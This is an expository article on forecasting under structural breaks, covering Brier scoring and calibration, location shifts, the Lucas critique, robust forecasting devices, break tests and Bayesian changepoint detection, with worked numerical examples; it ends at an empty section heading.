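# Forecasting When the Model of a Domain Breaks Down

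## What does it mean for a model of a domain to break?

Every forecast rests on assumptions about how some part of the world works, and sometimes those assumptions stop being true. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve for 18 years, assumed that self-interest would lead banks to protect their shareholders by watching the risks they took. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, he told a congressional committee that he had found "a flaw in the model" after "40 years or more" of considerable evidence that it worked.

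Economists, intelligence analysts and people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence have all faced the difficulty of forecasting when their models break down. A *framework* is the set of assumptions about how a domain works from which an analyst derives forecasts. It may be a system of equations or just a belief about how bankers behave. (Greenspan told the committee that everyone has a conceptual framework and needs one in order to exist.) A *forecast* is a statement about an outcome not yet known, here usually the probability of an event. A *structural break* is a lasting change in the process that generates events, so that relationships estimated from past data no longer hold. Breaks are hard to identify as they happen because nobody can yet observe whether the change will last. Greenspan said he did not know how significant or permanent the flaw in his framework was.

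### How to score a probability

Whether a framework has failed depends on how well its forecasts do. Probabilistic forecasts can be judged by their *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. A single forecast cannot show this. Some intelligence scholars have objected that most questions in their field are one of a kind, so nobody can rerun them to check a claim of 60%. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, reply that the aim is to grade the forecaster, not to measure the true chance of any one event, and that a large batch of different questions is enough to do so.

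Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine a meteorologist who predicts a 10% chance of rain every day in a region where it rains one day in ten. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. They lack *resolution*, the degree to which forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

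Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wanted a scoring system that forecasters could not game. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that other systems might make it easier for a forecaster to study the scoring than the weather. His score added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, double the modern version. Such a system is now called a *proper scoring rule*. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by stating something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, so when a framework is in doubt, an analyst who privately thinks the odds have moved but repeats last year's number to look consistent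 should expect a worse score.

The score also comes apart into pieces. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, traces the first such split to work by Sanders in 1963, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. Take all the occasions on which a forecaster states the same probability p, and let q be the frequency with which the event then happens. The expected score is

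q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is calibration error, and it vanishes when the stated probability matches the frequency. The term q(1 − q) is still there however good the forecaster's number is. Averaging over all the probabilities that the forecaster uses, and writing r for the overall rate of the event, gives

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + r(1 − r),

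where resolution is the average squared distance between each group's frequency q and the overall rate r. The meteorologist who always says 10% has no calibration error and no resolution, so she scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Suppose a colleague can pick out one day in five on which the chance of rain is 50%, and correctly says 0% on the others. Rain still falls on a tenth of all days, but the colleague's resolution is 0.04 and the score drops to 0.05.

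### Five situations that look like a break

Suppose a forecaster has been giving some kind of event a 10% chance, and it happens in two of the next five cases, an observed rate of 40%. Several different things could explain this, and they call for different responses.

A run of unlikely events may be luck. If the true chance is still 10%, two or more events will occur in five tries about 8% of the time, so someone who follows a dozen such topics should expect to see roughly one run like this even if nothing has changed. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of an ace on top of a well-shuffled deck, which does not show that the person who called it unlikely was wrong. A forecaster who was merely unlucky should leave the forecast alone, but only more cases can distinguish bad luck from bad judgement.

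A model may also have been wrong from the start, with an early record that made it look better than it was. This is easy to miss when the past was uniform, because a model that omits an important factor can still do well as long as that factor doesn't vary. Greenspan described the banks' risk models this way. He said their data generally covered only the past two decades, "a period of euphoria", and that capital requirements would have been much higher if the modellers had fitted the models to periods of stress. On that account, the underlying process may not have changed. The models left out part of its behaviour that older data would have shown, and the fix is to use more history.

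A real change in the process calls for nearly the opposite response, since the old data no longer describe it. Greenspan also described such a change in his testimony. Investors around the world wanted securities backed by subprime mortgages, and the pressure on lenders to supply them "collapsed subprime underwriting standards from 2005 forward". A default rate estimated on loans from before 2005 would then be a poor guide to defaults on later loans. Both accounts were probably true, though Greenspan told the committee that he still did not fully understand why the breakdown happened.

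A *measurement break* is a change in the instrument or definition that alters the recorded series without a matching change in the world. If a weather station installs a more sensitive gauge and drizzle begins to count as rain, the recorded frequency of rain rises even though the climate hasn't changed. Such breaks are routine in official statistics. *Measuring Discontinuities in Time Series Obtained with Repeated Sample Surveys* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2020) notes that statisticians often leave a survey's design alone as long as possible to keep its figures comparable, but that a redesign is eventually inevitable. A United Nations document on statistics lists differences in definitions, units, classifications and collection practices among the common obstacles to comparing figures over time. The framework may still be sound after a measurement break. In that case the analyst needs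 to link the old series to the new one, and changing the framework instead would damage something that worked.

The remaining possibility is that experts never agreed on a framework. Two schools of thought can agree that an event happens 10% of the time but dispute for decades why it does, and their forecasts differ only when conditions change. No statistical test on the data will reveal the dispute, because both schools accept the same data.

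A *contested* framework has rivals, each with current defenders and its own forecasts, and the difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each. A framework has *collapsed* when its forecasts have failed so badly that even its adherents can no longer rely on it, and they may have nothing to replace it with. The same framework can be contested first and collapse later, and Greenspan's was in dispute well before it failed. The committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, read out a 2006 column in which the economist Paul Krugman accused Greenspan of having "pooh-poohed warnings about an emerging bubble". Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, had also come to Greenspan's office with worries about predatory lending. The failure that shocked Greenspan therefore did not shock some of his critics. Greenspan also did not concede that the whole framework had failed. When Waxman asked whether he had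 been wrong, he answered "Partially", and maintained that derivatives markets other than credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default) were working well.

### What a break does to a score

Take the clearest of these cases, a real change. An event used to happen 10% of the time and now happens 40% of the time. One forecaster keeps saying 10%. Another learns the new rate at once and says 40%. Their expected Brier scores are:

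- Before the break, saying 10%: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.081 + 0.009 = **0.09**
- After the break, still saying 10%: 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.324 + 0.006 = **0.33**
- After the break, saying 40%: 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.144 + 0.096 = **0.24**

The forecaster who keeps saying 10% after the chance rises to 40% has a score that worsens by 0.24, from 0.09 to 0.33. Of that rise, 0.15 was unavoidable, because an event with a 40% chance is harder to predict than one with a 10% chance, and even a forecaster who knows the new rate scores 0.24. (This score equals the rise only by coincidence.) The other 0.09 comes from failing to adapt and equals the squared error in the stated probability, (0.4 − 0.1)².

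Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives general formulas for the two parts. If the true rate moves from q to q + ε, the best attainable expected score changes by ε(1 − 2q − ε), and a forecast that is off by ε adds a further ε². Because the second term is a square, failing to notice a small shift adds very little to the score. If the rate had moved only from 10% to 20%, the unavoidable increase would have been 0.07, and failing to notice would have added just 0.01. An outdated framework can therefore stay in use through many small shifts without giving anyone much reason to complain.

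Hoessly also warns against comparing Brier scores between populations with different event rates, and a break creates two such populations, one before it and one after. Suppose the example is reversed, so that the rate falls from 40% to 10%, and a forecaster who was rightly saying 40% keeps saying it. The expected score improves from 0.24 to 0.18, although a forecaster who knew the new rate would get 0.09. A manager who watched only the average score would conclude that things were going well. The useful comparison is between the forecaster's score and the score that was achievable in the same period.

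In a similar small example from Brier's original paper, it rained on three of ten forecast occasions, where the long-run climate record might have suggested a rate of, say, 0.2. Forecasting 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44 on his doubled scale, and forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored a better 0.42. The forecaster gets credit for recognising that the period is unusual, even without being able to tell which days are more likely to be wet.

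### Why a good record is not a guarantee

The forecaster who says 10% is perfectly calibrated before the break and badly calibrated after it, despite making the same forecast with the same care. This can happen because calibration is a relation between forecasts and a particular set of events, and the events have changed. Machines can lose calibration in the same way. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used to judge other models' output, notes that calibration commonly degrades under distribution shift, the machine-learning term for new cases that differ statistically from those used to build the system.

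Forecasters' records from before the break also cannot show who will forecast well after it. One forecaster may give an event a 10% chance because she understands what causes it and would notice if those causes changed. Another may give the same number because the rate was 10% last year. As long as the rate holds, their forecasts and scores will be identical.

Combining the records from before and after the break makes the problem worse. Suppose both periods have the same number of cases, and a third forecaster gives a probability of 25% in every case.

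| Forecaster | Expected score before | Expected score after | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Always says 25% | 0.1125 | 0.2625 | 0.1875 |
| Says 10%, then 40% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.165 |

Over the whole record the event happened 25% of the time, so the forecaster who always said 25% looks perfectly calibrated despite being wrong in both periods. The forecaster who stayed at 10% has an overall calibration error of (0.25 − 0.1)² = 0.0225, a quarter of the 0.09 error since the change. The forecaster who adapted beats the constant 25% entirely through resolution, because their forecasts distinguish the period when the event was rare from the period when it was common. Anyone reading a calibration figure for a long record therefore also needs to know whether the record spans a change.

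A forecaster who may be facing a break has three tasks. The first is to notice the break early enough to matter, without mistaking every run of bad luck for one. The second is to recover by bringing forecasts back into line with the changed process. This was simple in the worked example because the break was a *location shift* (a change in the average level of what one is forecasting), and the event settled at a steady new rate that anyone could learn by counting. The third is to forecast when the old framework has failed and no successor has earned acceptance, but people still need probabilities to make decisions. The forecaster must then assign some probability to the *catch-all hypothesis*, that none of the explanations under consideration is true.

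## Why do forecasts fail after a break, and what repairs them?

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry, later joined by Jennifer Castle, have argued since the 1990s that economic forecasts go badly wrong mainly because of location shifts, which ruin the forecasts even of a model that was exactly right beforehand. Every model of an economy is wrong somewhere, but while the economy stays much the same, this rarely makes its forecasts much worse than its past record would suggest. The traditional theory of economic forecasting assumed that the model was a good picture of the economy and that the economy would change little, so the natural response to badly wrong forecasts was to build a better model. Clements, Hendry and Castle think this response mostly misdiagnoses the problem.

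A small example shows why. Suppose a quantity y, say an inflation rate in percent, follows the rule

y(t) = m + 0.5(y(t−1) − m) + noise.

Here m is the long-run mean, and half of any gap between y and m carries over into the next period. The noise is unpredictable, averages zero and has standard deviation σ. For many years m is 10.

An analyst who knows this rule makes errors with variance σ², the smallest possible. Another analyst hasn't noticed the carry-over and forecasts 10 every time. This second model is wrong, and its errors have a variance of 1.33σ². But its errors still average zero and have the same variance as they did on past data, so the model forecasts about as well as it fitted that data.

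If m now falls to 4, the next outcomes, leaving out the noise, are 7, 5.5 and 4.75. The first analyst, whose model was perfect before the fall, forecasts 10, 8.5 and 7.75. The error is −3 every period, even as new data come in, because each forecast misses half the fall of 6. The outcomes settle at 4 and the forecasts at 7, since the model still predicts that y will move back towards the old mean of 10. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) derives the same repeated error for the much larger systems of equations that macroeconomists use.

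A change in the slope is far less harmful if the mean stays the same. Suppose the mean m remains 10 but the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The old model's forecasts now have an added error of 0.3 times the gap between y and 10. Since y is above 10 about as often as below it, these added errors average out to zero, but they raise the error variance from σ² to 1.25σ².

The condition about the mean is essential, though. The original rule can also be written as y(t) = 5 + 0.5y(t−1) + noise. If the slope rises to 0.8 while the 5 stays fixed, the long-run mean jumps from 10 to 25, so the slope change causes a location shift.

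Clements and Hendry sort the sources of forecast error into seven kinds, according to whether they push forecasts persistently in one direction.

| Source of error | In the example | Systematic? |
|---|---|---|
| The mean shifts after the analyst builds the model | m falls from 10 to 4 | Yes |
| A slope changes | 0.5 becomes 0.8 and m stays at 10 | No |
| The model already had the wrong mean | The analyst missed an earlier fall and uses 12 | Yes |
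| The model has the wrong dynamics | The analyst ignores the carry-over | No |
| The latest figure is wrong | y was 10 but the published figure is 7 | It can be |
| The estimates are imprecise | A short sample gives a slope of 0.4 | Very little |
| New shocks arrive | The noise | No |

The worst breaks are also the easiest to detect afterwards, because the errors are mostly in the same direction. Slope changes are harder to detect, but they can still mislead a government that chooses a policy by using the model's slope to estimate how strongly y will respond.

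### Why relations shift when policy does

Breaks can come from new laws, new technology, political upheaval or changes in finance. Policy changes can also cause them, and Lucas explained why in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The equations in an economic model summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect to happen. A new policy changes those expectations, so people decide differently and the equations estimated under the old policy stop holding. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

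One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier work had estimated the effect of such credits as if each one were permanent. But when a credit is temporary, firms hurry to buy before it ends. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. With plausible figures for the cost of capital and depreciation, its effect on investment was about 4.5 times as large as the standard method implied, though he thought assuming more realistic delays would reduce the ratio somewhat.

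Another example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In Lucas's model, output rises above normal only when prices rise faster than sellers expected. While average inflation is steady, expected inflation is a constant, so an economist who plots output against inflation will find a reliable relation. If the government then raises inflation permanently to get more output, expectations catch up, and the constant in the relation falls enough to cancel the gain. That fall is a location shift, which the government caused by relying on the old relation.

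Lucas thought his argument was fundamental for judging policies but "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts. When an equation's recent errors were all on one side, forecasters already corrected it by moving its constant by the average of those errors. He believed this was why the forecasters who ran the Wharton model, a large model of the US economy, did better than its published version.

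### Repairs that work like insurance

The adjustment Lucas described is now called an *intercept correction*. Its simplest form adds the last error to the next forecast. In the example, the old model's forecast for the second period is 8.5 and its last error was −3, so the corrected forecast is 5.5, which is right. The same correction works in every later period.

The correction also adds noise, because the last error contains the last period's noise as well as the shift. That noise combines with the new period's noise in the next forecast error, doubling the variance from σ² to 2σ². The expected squared error is therefore 9 + σ² without the correction and 2σ² with it, so the correction helps when σ is below 3. If σ is 1, correcting lowers the expected squared error from 10 to 2, but if σ is 4, it raises it from 25 to 32, and the forecaster would do better to accept the bias.

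Correcting by the average of several recent errors is a compromise. With four errors, the variance falls to 1.25σ², but the bias takes four periods to disappear.

*Differencing* gives exactly the same forecast as adding the last error, with the same noise. The analyst subtracts last period's equation from this period's, which removes m. The forecast becomes y(t−1) + 0.5(y(t−1) − y(t−2)), the last value plus half the last change. For the second period this gives 7 − 1.5 = 5.5.

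A cruder option is a *no-change forecast*, which repeats the last value. In the example, its errors start at −3 and halve each time. *Exponential smoothing* adjusts the previous forecast by a fraction of its error, and *pooling* averages several forecasts. The table compares these rules, using a smoothing fraction of one half and a pool of the old model and its corrected version.

| Rule | Average error in periods 1 to 4 | Noise variance |
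|---|---|---|
| Old model | −3, −3, −3, −3 | σ² |
| Old model plus last error, or differenced | −3, 0, 0, 0 | 2σ² |
| No change | −3, −1.5, −0.75, −0.375 | 1.33σ² |
| Exponential smoothing | −3, −3, −2.25, −1.5 | 1.19σ² |
| Pool | −3, −1.5, −1.5, −1.5 | 1.25σ² |

All of the repairs in the table are forms of insurance. The forecaster pays a premium of extra noise in calm periods and collects after a location shift. Forecasting rules with this property are called *robust devices*. Which one is best depends on how noisy the series is and how long ago the shift happened. With σ at 1, adding the last error is clearly best in the second period, but by the third the no-change forecast has edged ahead. The pool has a lower expected squared error than either of its two ingredients when σ is between about 1.7 and 5.2. (Pooling is also a way to combine rival frameworks, which raises other problems.)

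Repeating the last number can beat a carefully built model. According to Clements and Hendry, this is because the last outcome came from the economy as it now is, so it already reflects the new mean and any influence the economist left out, without anyone having to know what these are. They concede that this method does not really forecast, and "closely tracks outcomes after the event".

Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022), in *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts*, average over several no-change-style estimates to reduce their noise. They report that this greatly reduced the persistent errors in professional and model-based forecasts of UK productivity and US Treasury yields.

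*SynForecast* (2026) made a more controlled comparison using 300 artificial monthly series, each with a single jump of about three standard deviations. When the jump came six months before the forecast, exponential smoothing performed far better than either a neural network or a rule that repeated the value from a year earlier. The neural network used only the last 18 months of data, so it did badly when the jump fell within those months and was almost unaffected by earlier jumps.

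The correction can also make forecasts worse when there has been no break. Suppose y drops to 7 because of unusually bad luck, and m is still 10. The old model correctly forecasts 8.5 for the next period, and the corrected forecast of 5.5 is too low by 3. Or suppose y was really 10 and the statistics office published 7 by mistake. The next outcome will then be 10 on average, so the old model's forecast is too low by 1.5 and the corrected one by 4.5. The forecaster cannot tell from a single surprising figure whether the cause was a break, bad luck or a publication error.

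Correction also relies on errors that persist. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) simulated a break that made two series much less persistent, and found that two versions of the correction raised a pooled forecast's mean squared error by 11% and 21%. When the break made the series more persistent, the same corrections cut the error by 45% and 38%.

### The test on British data

Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015), in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, worked out how robust devices should perform under several such complications and applied them to US output. They also compared models on British data, estimating them on GDP from 1958 to 2007 and then forecasting one quarter ahead for each of the 14 quarters from the start of 2008 to the middle of 2011. This period included what was then the deepest British recession since the Second World War.

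The entrants included an autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own past, and a vector autoregression, which also uses inflation and interest rates. The table gives results for annual GDP growth in percentage points. A negative average error means the forecasts were too optimistic.

| Forecast | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | −1.13 | 1.65 |
| Autoregression plus last error | −0.10 | 0.98 |
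| Vector autoregression | −1.21 | 2.04 |
| Vector autoregression with past breaks modelled | −1.95 | 2.62 |
| Differenced vector autoregression | −0.02 | 1.14 |
| No change | −0.11 | 1.61 |
| Pool of twelve forecasts | −0.44 | 1.16 |

The ordinary models had fitted the past best, but they failed as the theory predicts, because they kept forecasting a return to the old growth rate. Adding the last error to the forecast, or differencing the model, removed nearly all of the bias. The differenced vector autoregression used the same estimates as the ordinary one, so building the original model was still useful. The no-change forecast also removed most of the bias, but it was so noisy that it was hardly more accurate overall than the plain autoregression. Pooling did respectably but never ranked first or second, presumably because the pool still contained the models that had failed.

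Unemployment was different. The economists estimated models on annual data from 1865 to 2008 and forecast the next six years. GDP had fallen by about 6%, and a rule of thumb based on earlier recessions would have predicted a huge rise in unemployment, but it rose from 5.5% to only about 8%. In the early 1990s, a 2% fall in GDP had taken it from 7% to 10%.

Yet the ordinary models forecast unemployment well. They related it to the gap between the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and the growth rate of the economy. Growth collapsed, which should have raised unemployment, but the Bank of England cut its interest rate to 0.5% and bought bonds to push down long-term rates. The two shifts largely offset each other, so unemployment had no location shift of its own to make the forecasts fail.

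In that case, guarding against a shift by adding the last error made the forecasts worse, raising the vector autoregression's root mean squared error from 0.90 to 1.10 percentage points. Modelling past breaks helped this time, lowering the error to 0.79, the best result. In two earlier periods when unemployment did shift, 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, robust devices gave the most accurate forecasts.

These tests are small, and the GDP forecasts used figures as published in July 2011, some of which differed from what forecasters had seen at the time. The tests' main weakness as a guide to practice is that a forecaster in 2008 had to choose a device before knowing which series would shift.

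### When the shift has not reached the data

Every rule in the earlier table misses the first period by the full 3, because there is no error to correct for yet. The surge in US inflation in 2021 shows how large such a miss can be. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) reports that annualised monthly inflation averaged 6.93% that year, while a standard model estimated on data up to December 2020 forecast 3.52%. Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89%, even though the later rounds could use much of the year's data. A model whose coefficients could drift over time did worst, at 1.73%, because it had adapted to the unusually low inflation of 2020.

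Stevanović corrected the forecast for 2021 using past forecast errors. The same kind of model, estimated on data up to January 1978, had forecast too little inflation for the following 12 months. Adding those errors to the 2021 forecast gave 6.83%, almost exactly right. Averaging the errors from many starting dates between 1973 and 1980 gave 5.00%, which was less accurate.

The near-perfect figure overstates the method's accuracy, because the corrected forecast was often far off in individual months and the errors partly cancelled over the year. For example, it gave 8.3% for August, when inflation was 3.4%, and 4.7% for October, when it was 11.5%. The choice of 1978 also benefited from hindsight, although Stevanović had used the 1970s as a guide in May 2021. The exact starting date mattered less, since every one from September 1977 to April 1979 gave between 6% and 8%. The harder part is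 deciding beforehand that the coming year will resemble the 1970s rather than the quiet decades since. There were some grounds for this in late 2020, including severe supply-chain problems and recovering oil prices.

Forecasters can also borrow an adjustment from other series that have been through a comparable shock. *postshock* (2026) implements this approach in software. Either way, forecasters haven't yet observed the error, so they rely on a judgement about which past case is similar.

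### When the shift lies inside the data

The opposite problem is an older break in the data used to estimate the model. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, found a case in which describing such a break as accurately as possible made the forecasts much worse.

One study estimated a simple autoregression on monthly UK GDP for 2019 and 2020, including the enormous fall during the first Covid lockdown. The model fitted those data terribly but forecast January 2021 to June 2022 well. An algorithm then searched for breaks and added terms for them, either for single months or for lasting steps in the level. The resulting model followed the lockdown closely, but its forecasts were very bad.

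They explain the crude model's success by considering what happens when an analyst ignores a shift. Suppose the analyst estimates the rule from the earlier example, allowing for only one mean, on data in which m was 10 for the first half and 4 for the second, with σ equal to 1. The estimated mean is 7. Because the data stay above 7 for a long time and then below it for a long time, they look strongly persistent, and the estimated slope is about 0.94 instead of 0.5. From a current value of 4, the model forecasts 4.2. The estimated mean is 3 too high, but the error in the slope nearly offsets this by accidentally making the model forecast almost no change.

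The authors suspected that the more detailed model failed because the algorithm had described the wrong kind of break. A step term allows the constant to change but assumes that the slope stays the same. If the slope changed, that assumption distorts the estimates and makes the forecasts worse. Their remedy is to multiply each step term by the previous value of the series, which lets the slope differ before and after the break, and then keep whichever terms the data support.

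The remedy worked well for long-run UK unemployment. The root mean squared error was 0.67 percentage points with no break terms, 0.65 with steps, and 0.40 when the slope could also change in 1974. It worked less well for wage growth, where it reduced the error from 3.36 to 2.59, but a model that ignored the breaks had an error of 1.89 and a simple autoregression had an error of 1.68.

It did not repair the GDP forecasts that had prompted the research. Castle and colleagues repaired them by dropping all the step terms and keeping only separate terms for March and April 2020, which treated the lockdown as a brief interruption. The slope in that model was 0.79, almost the same as the crude autoregression's 0.80, so exaggerated persistence explains little in this case. They conclude that the dynamics of GDP had not changed after all, and that modelling often requires judgement. They chose the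 two months after the first set of forecasts had failed, drawing on separate research into the pandemic.

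## How soon can a break be noticed, and how much old data should be kept?

A forecaster who could detect a break as it happened would accept the drawbacks of a robust device only when it was needed. But any rule for detecting breaks trades delay against false alarms. Suppose a series has averaged 0 for years, with noise of standard deviation 1, and may one day shift to an average of 2. An analyst who raises the alarm at any reading above 2 will catch the shift after two readings on average, but will also raise a false alarm about once every 44 periods. If she waits for a reading above 3, false alarms fall to about one in 740 periods, but catching the shift takes more than six readings on average. Methods that pool evidence from many readings do better, but they face the same trade-off.

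### Testing for a break

The economist Gregory Chow published the classic test in 1960. It requires the date of the suspected break. The analyst fits the model once to all n observations, then separately to the data before and after that date, and checks how far the squared errors fall:

F = [(S − S′)/k] / [S′/(n − 2k)].

Here S is the sum of squared errors from the single fit, S′ is the total from the two separate fits, and k is the number of coefficients. If only the mean can shift and the noise is known, the test statistic is the difference between the two averages, divided by its standard error and then squared. Suppose 20 readings average 0 and the next 5 average 1, with noise of standard deviation 1. The standard error is √(1/20 + 1/5) = 0.5, so the statistic is 4, just above the usual cutoff of 3.84. When the series is stable, the statistic exceeds that cutoff 5% of the time.

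The cutoff for a Chow test is valid only if the analyst chose the break date without looking at the data. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists believe the shock slowed growth because they saw growth slow afterwards, so anyone who runs a Chow test on 1974 is testing that belief on the data that prompted it.

One solution is to calculate the statistic for every plausible date, take the largest, and use a higher cutoff to allow for the search. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, did this for a seven-coefficient model of US GDP from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, just over the 1% cutoff of 26.7, which would have been 18.5 for a date fixed in advance. But these cutoffs assume a large sample. When Hansen simulated data with no break, statistics that large turned up about 11% of the time. The date of the break was also unclear. One method gave a 90% interval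 from 1979 to 1982, and another gave 1981 to 2011.

A series can also break more than once. Bai and Perron (1995), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, estimate the break dates by minimising the total squared error when each segment has its own coefficients. For the readings 1, −1, 0, 3, 2, 4, a single mean leaves a squared error of 17.5. Splitting after the third reading gives means of 0 and 3 and reduces the error to 4, while every other split leaves at least 10. Extra breaks always reduce the error, so Bai and Perron also test whether adding another break reduces it by more than chance would.

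Five breaks can fall in about 71.5 million ways in a series of 100 readings, but these arrangements all reuse the same 5,050 possible segments. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) describes a search algorithm that takes advantage of this, so the number of calculations grows only with the square of the series length.

The main weakness of these tests for forecasters is at the end of the sample. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price note in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (2013) that analysts typically have to assume that the last 5% to 15% of the data contains no break. In Hansen's GDP data, 15% is nearly eight years.

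The tests aren't designed for repeated use either. Someone who ran an independent test at the 5% level every quarter for ten years would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Monitoring methods use stricter thresholds to control the overall false-alarm rate, but they take longer to detect a break. One of them, CUSUM, adds up successive forecast errors, which tend to cancel while the model holds and accumulate after a location shift.

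Data revisions also make it harder to tell whether a break has occurred. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* reports that conclusions about whether Canada's productivity trend had fallen since 1990 varied considerably from year to year, as statisticians revised old figures and added new ones.

### A running probability

A Bayesian forecaster can give the probability that a break has happened instead of declaring that it has or hasn't. If the mean of the earlier series has a 2% chance of shifting from 0 to 2 in any period, the odds of a break are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 before the next reading. A reading of 2 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely if the mean is now 2 as if it is still 0, so it raises the odds to 0.151, a probability of 13%. Each further reading of 2 multiplies the odds by another 7.4.

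| Readings of 2 in a row | Breaks start 2% of the time | Breaks start 0.2% of the time | 2%, but size of shift unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1.5% | 4% |
| 2 | 53% | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 89% | 45% | 59% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 90% |

These figures ignore breaks that begin after the first reading. Including them would raise the 53% to 56% and the 89% to 91%.

A forecaster who thinks breaks are ten times rarer needs about one more reading to become equally confident. Not knowing the size of the shift also adds about one reading. (The last column assumes that the new mean comes from a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation 2.) A small shift takes much longer to notice. If the mean moves only to 1 and every reading is 1, each one multiplies the odds of a break by just 1.65, so the probability passes 50% after eight readings instead of two.

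The forecast for the next period is the average of 0 and 2, weighted by these probabilities. In the 2% column, it rises from 0.26 to 1.05 to 1.78 over the first three readings, whereas a no-change forecast would jump to 2 immediately.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, turned this idea into a general method. Their algorithm tracks the *run length*, the time since the last break, and keeps a probability for every possible value. In each period the run either grows by one or drops to zero. For each run length there is a separate forecast that uses only the data since the supposed break. When a new reading arrives, the algorithm does the following:

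1. It multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability that the corresponding forecast had given to the new reading.
2. It splits the result between "no break", which lengthens the run by one, and "break", which resets it to zero, using the assumed break rate.
3. It rescales everything to add up to 1, and averages the updated forecasts using these weights.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from drilling a well, daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975, and British coal-mining disasters over more than a century. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero where the average visibly jumped, and the forecasts became less certain just afterwards, as they should when few relevant data remain. They assumed one break per 250 readings on average for the first two series and one per 1,000 weeks for the disasters. They did not compare the method's forecast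 errors with those of a simpler rule in any of these demonstrations.

A single odd reading is ambiguous under any of these methods. Suppose a reading has a 2% chance of being a one-off error, in addition to the 2% chance of a break, and that such errors also centre on 2 with the same spread. After one reading of 2, a break and an error each have a probability of about 12%. The reading is equally likely under both, so it cannot distinguish them. If the next reading is 0, the probability of a break falls to about 2%. If the next reading is also 2, the probability rises to about 50% (ignoring any further errors or breaks).

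A model that doesn't allow for measurement errors can greatly overestimate the probability of a break. In the original example, a single reading of 4 would raise that probability to 89%, the same as three readings of 2, even though 4 is unlikely under either mean. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) adapts the method to data that contain such readings. A lasting measurement break is even harder to handle, because further readings from the new instrument will look just like a real shift. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs outside evidence, such as data from a period when both instruments were running.

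### How much old data to keep

After a break, the obvious response is to discard everything older. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that keeping some of it can give better forecasts. Suppose the analyst estimates the current mean by averaging v readings from after the break and w from before it. The shift is d and the noise variance is s². The expected squared error of the estimate is

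(wd/(v + w))² + s²/(v + w).

The first term is the squared bias, because old readings pull the average towards the old mean. The second is noise, which shrinks as the sample grows. With five new readings and s = 2, the new readings alone give an error of 4/5 = 0.80. Adding five old ones lowers it to 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65 if the shift is 1, but raises it to 2.25 + 0.40 = 2.65 if the shift is 3. With the smaller shift, keeping three old readings is best, at 0.64, while keeping fifty gives 0.90, which is worse than keeping none.

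Rearranging the formula shows that old readings help only when d is smaller than s√(1/v + 1/w), which is 1.26 in this example. This threshold is also the standard error of the difference between the old and new averages, so old readings help only when the shift is too small to measure reliably. The forecaster will rarely know that the shift is this small.

Pesaran and Timmermann show that old data are also more useful when there are few new readings or when the new readings are noisier than the old ones.

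By the same reasoning, a break test should check whether a break is large enough that discarding the old data would improve the forecast. Boot and Pick (2017) develop such a test in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*. When the break date is known, the 5% cutoff rises from 3.84 to 7.00, so the statistic of 4 in the earlier example would no longer justify discarding the old data. When the date is unknown, the break may have to be up to three times as large before it is worth modelling. In a large collection of macroeconomic and financial series, Boot and Pick found that breaks that mattered for forecasting were two to three times rarer than a standard test indicated. Acting only on those breaks gave a substantially lower average squared error than acting on every break the standard test found.

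### Averaging over windows

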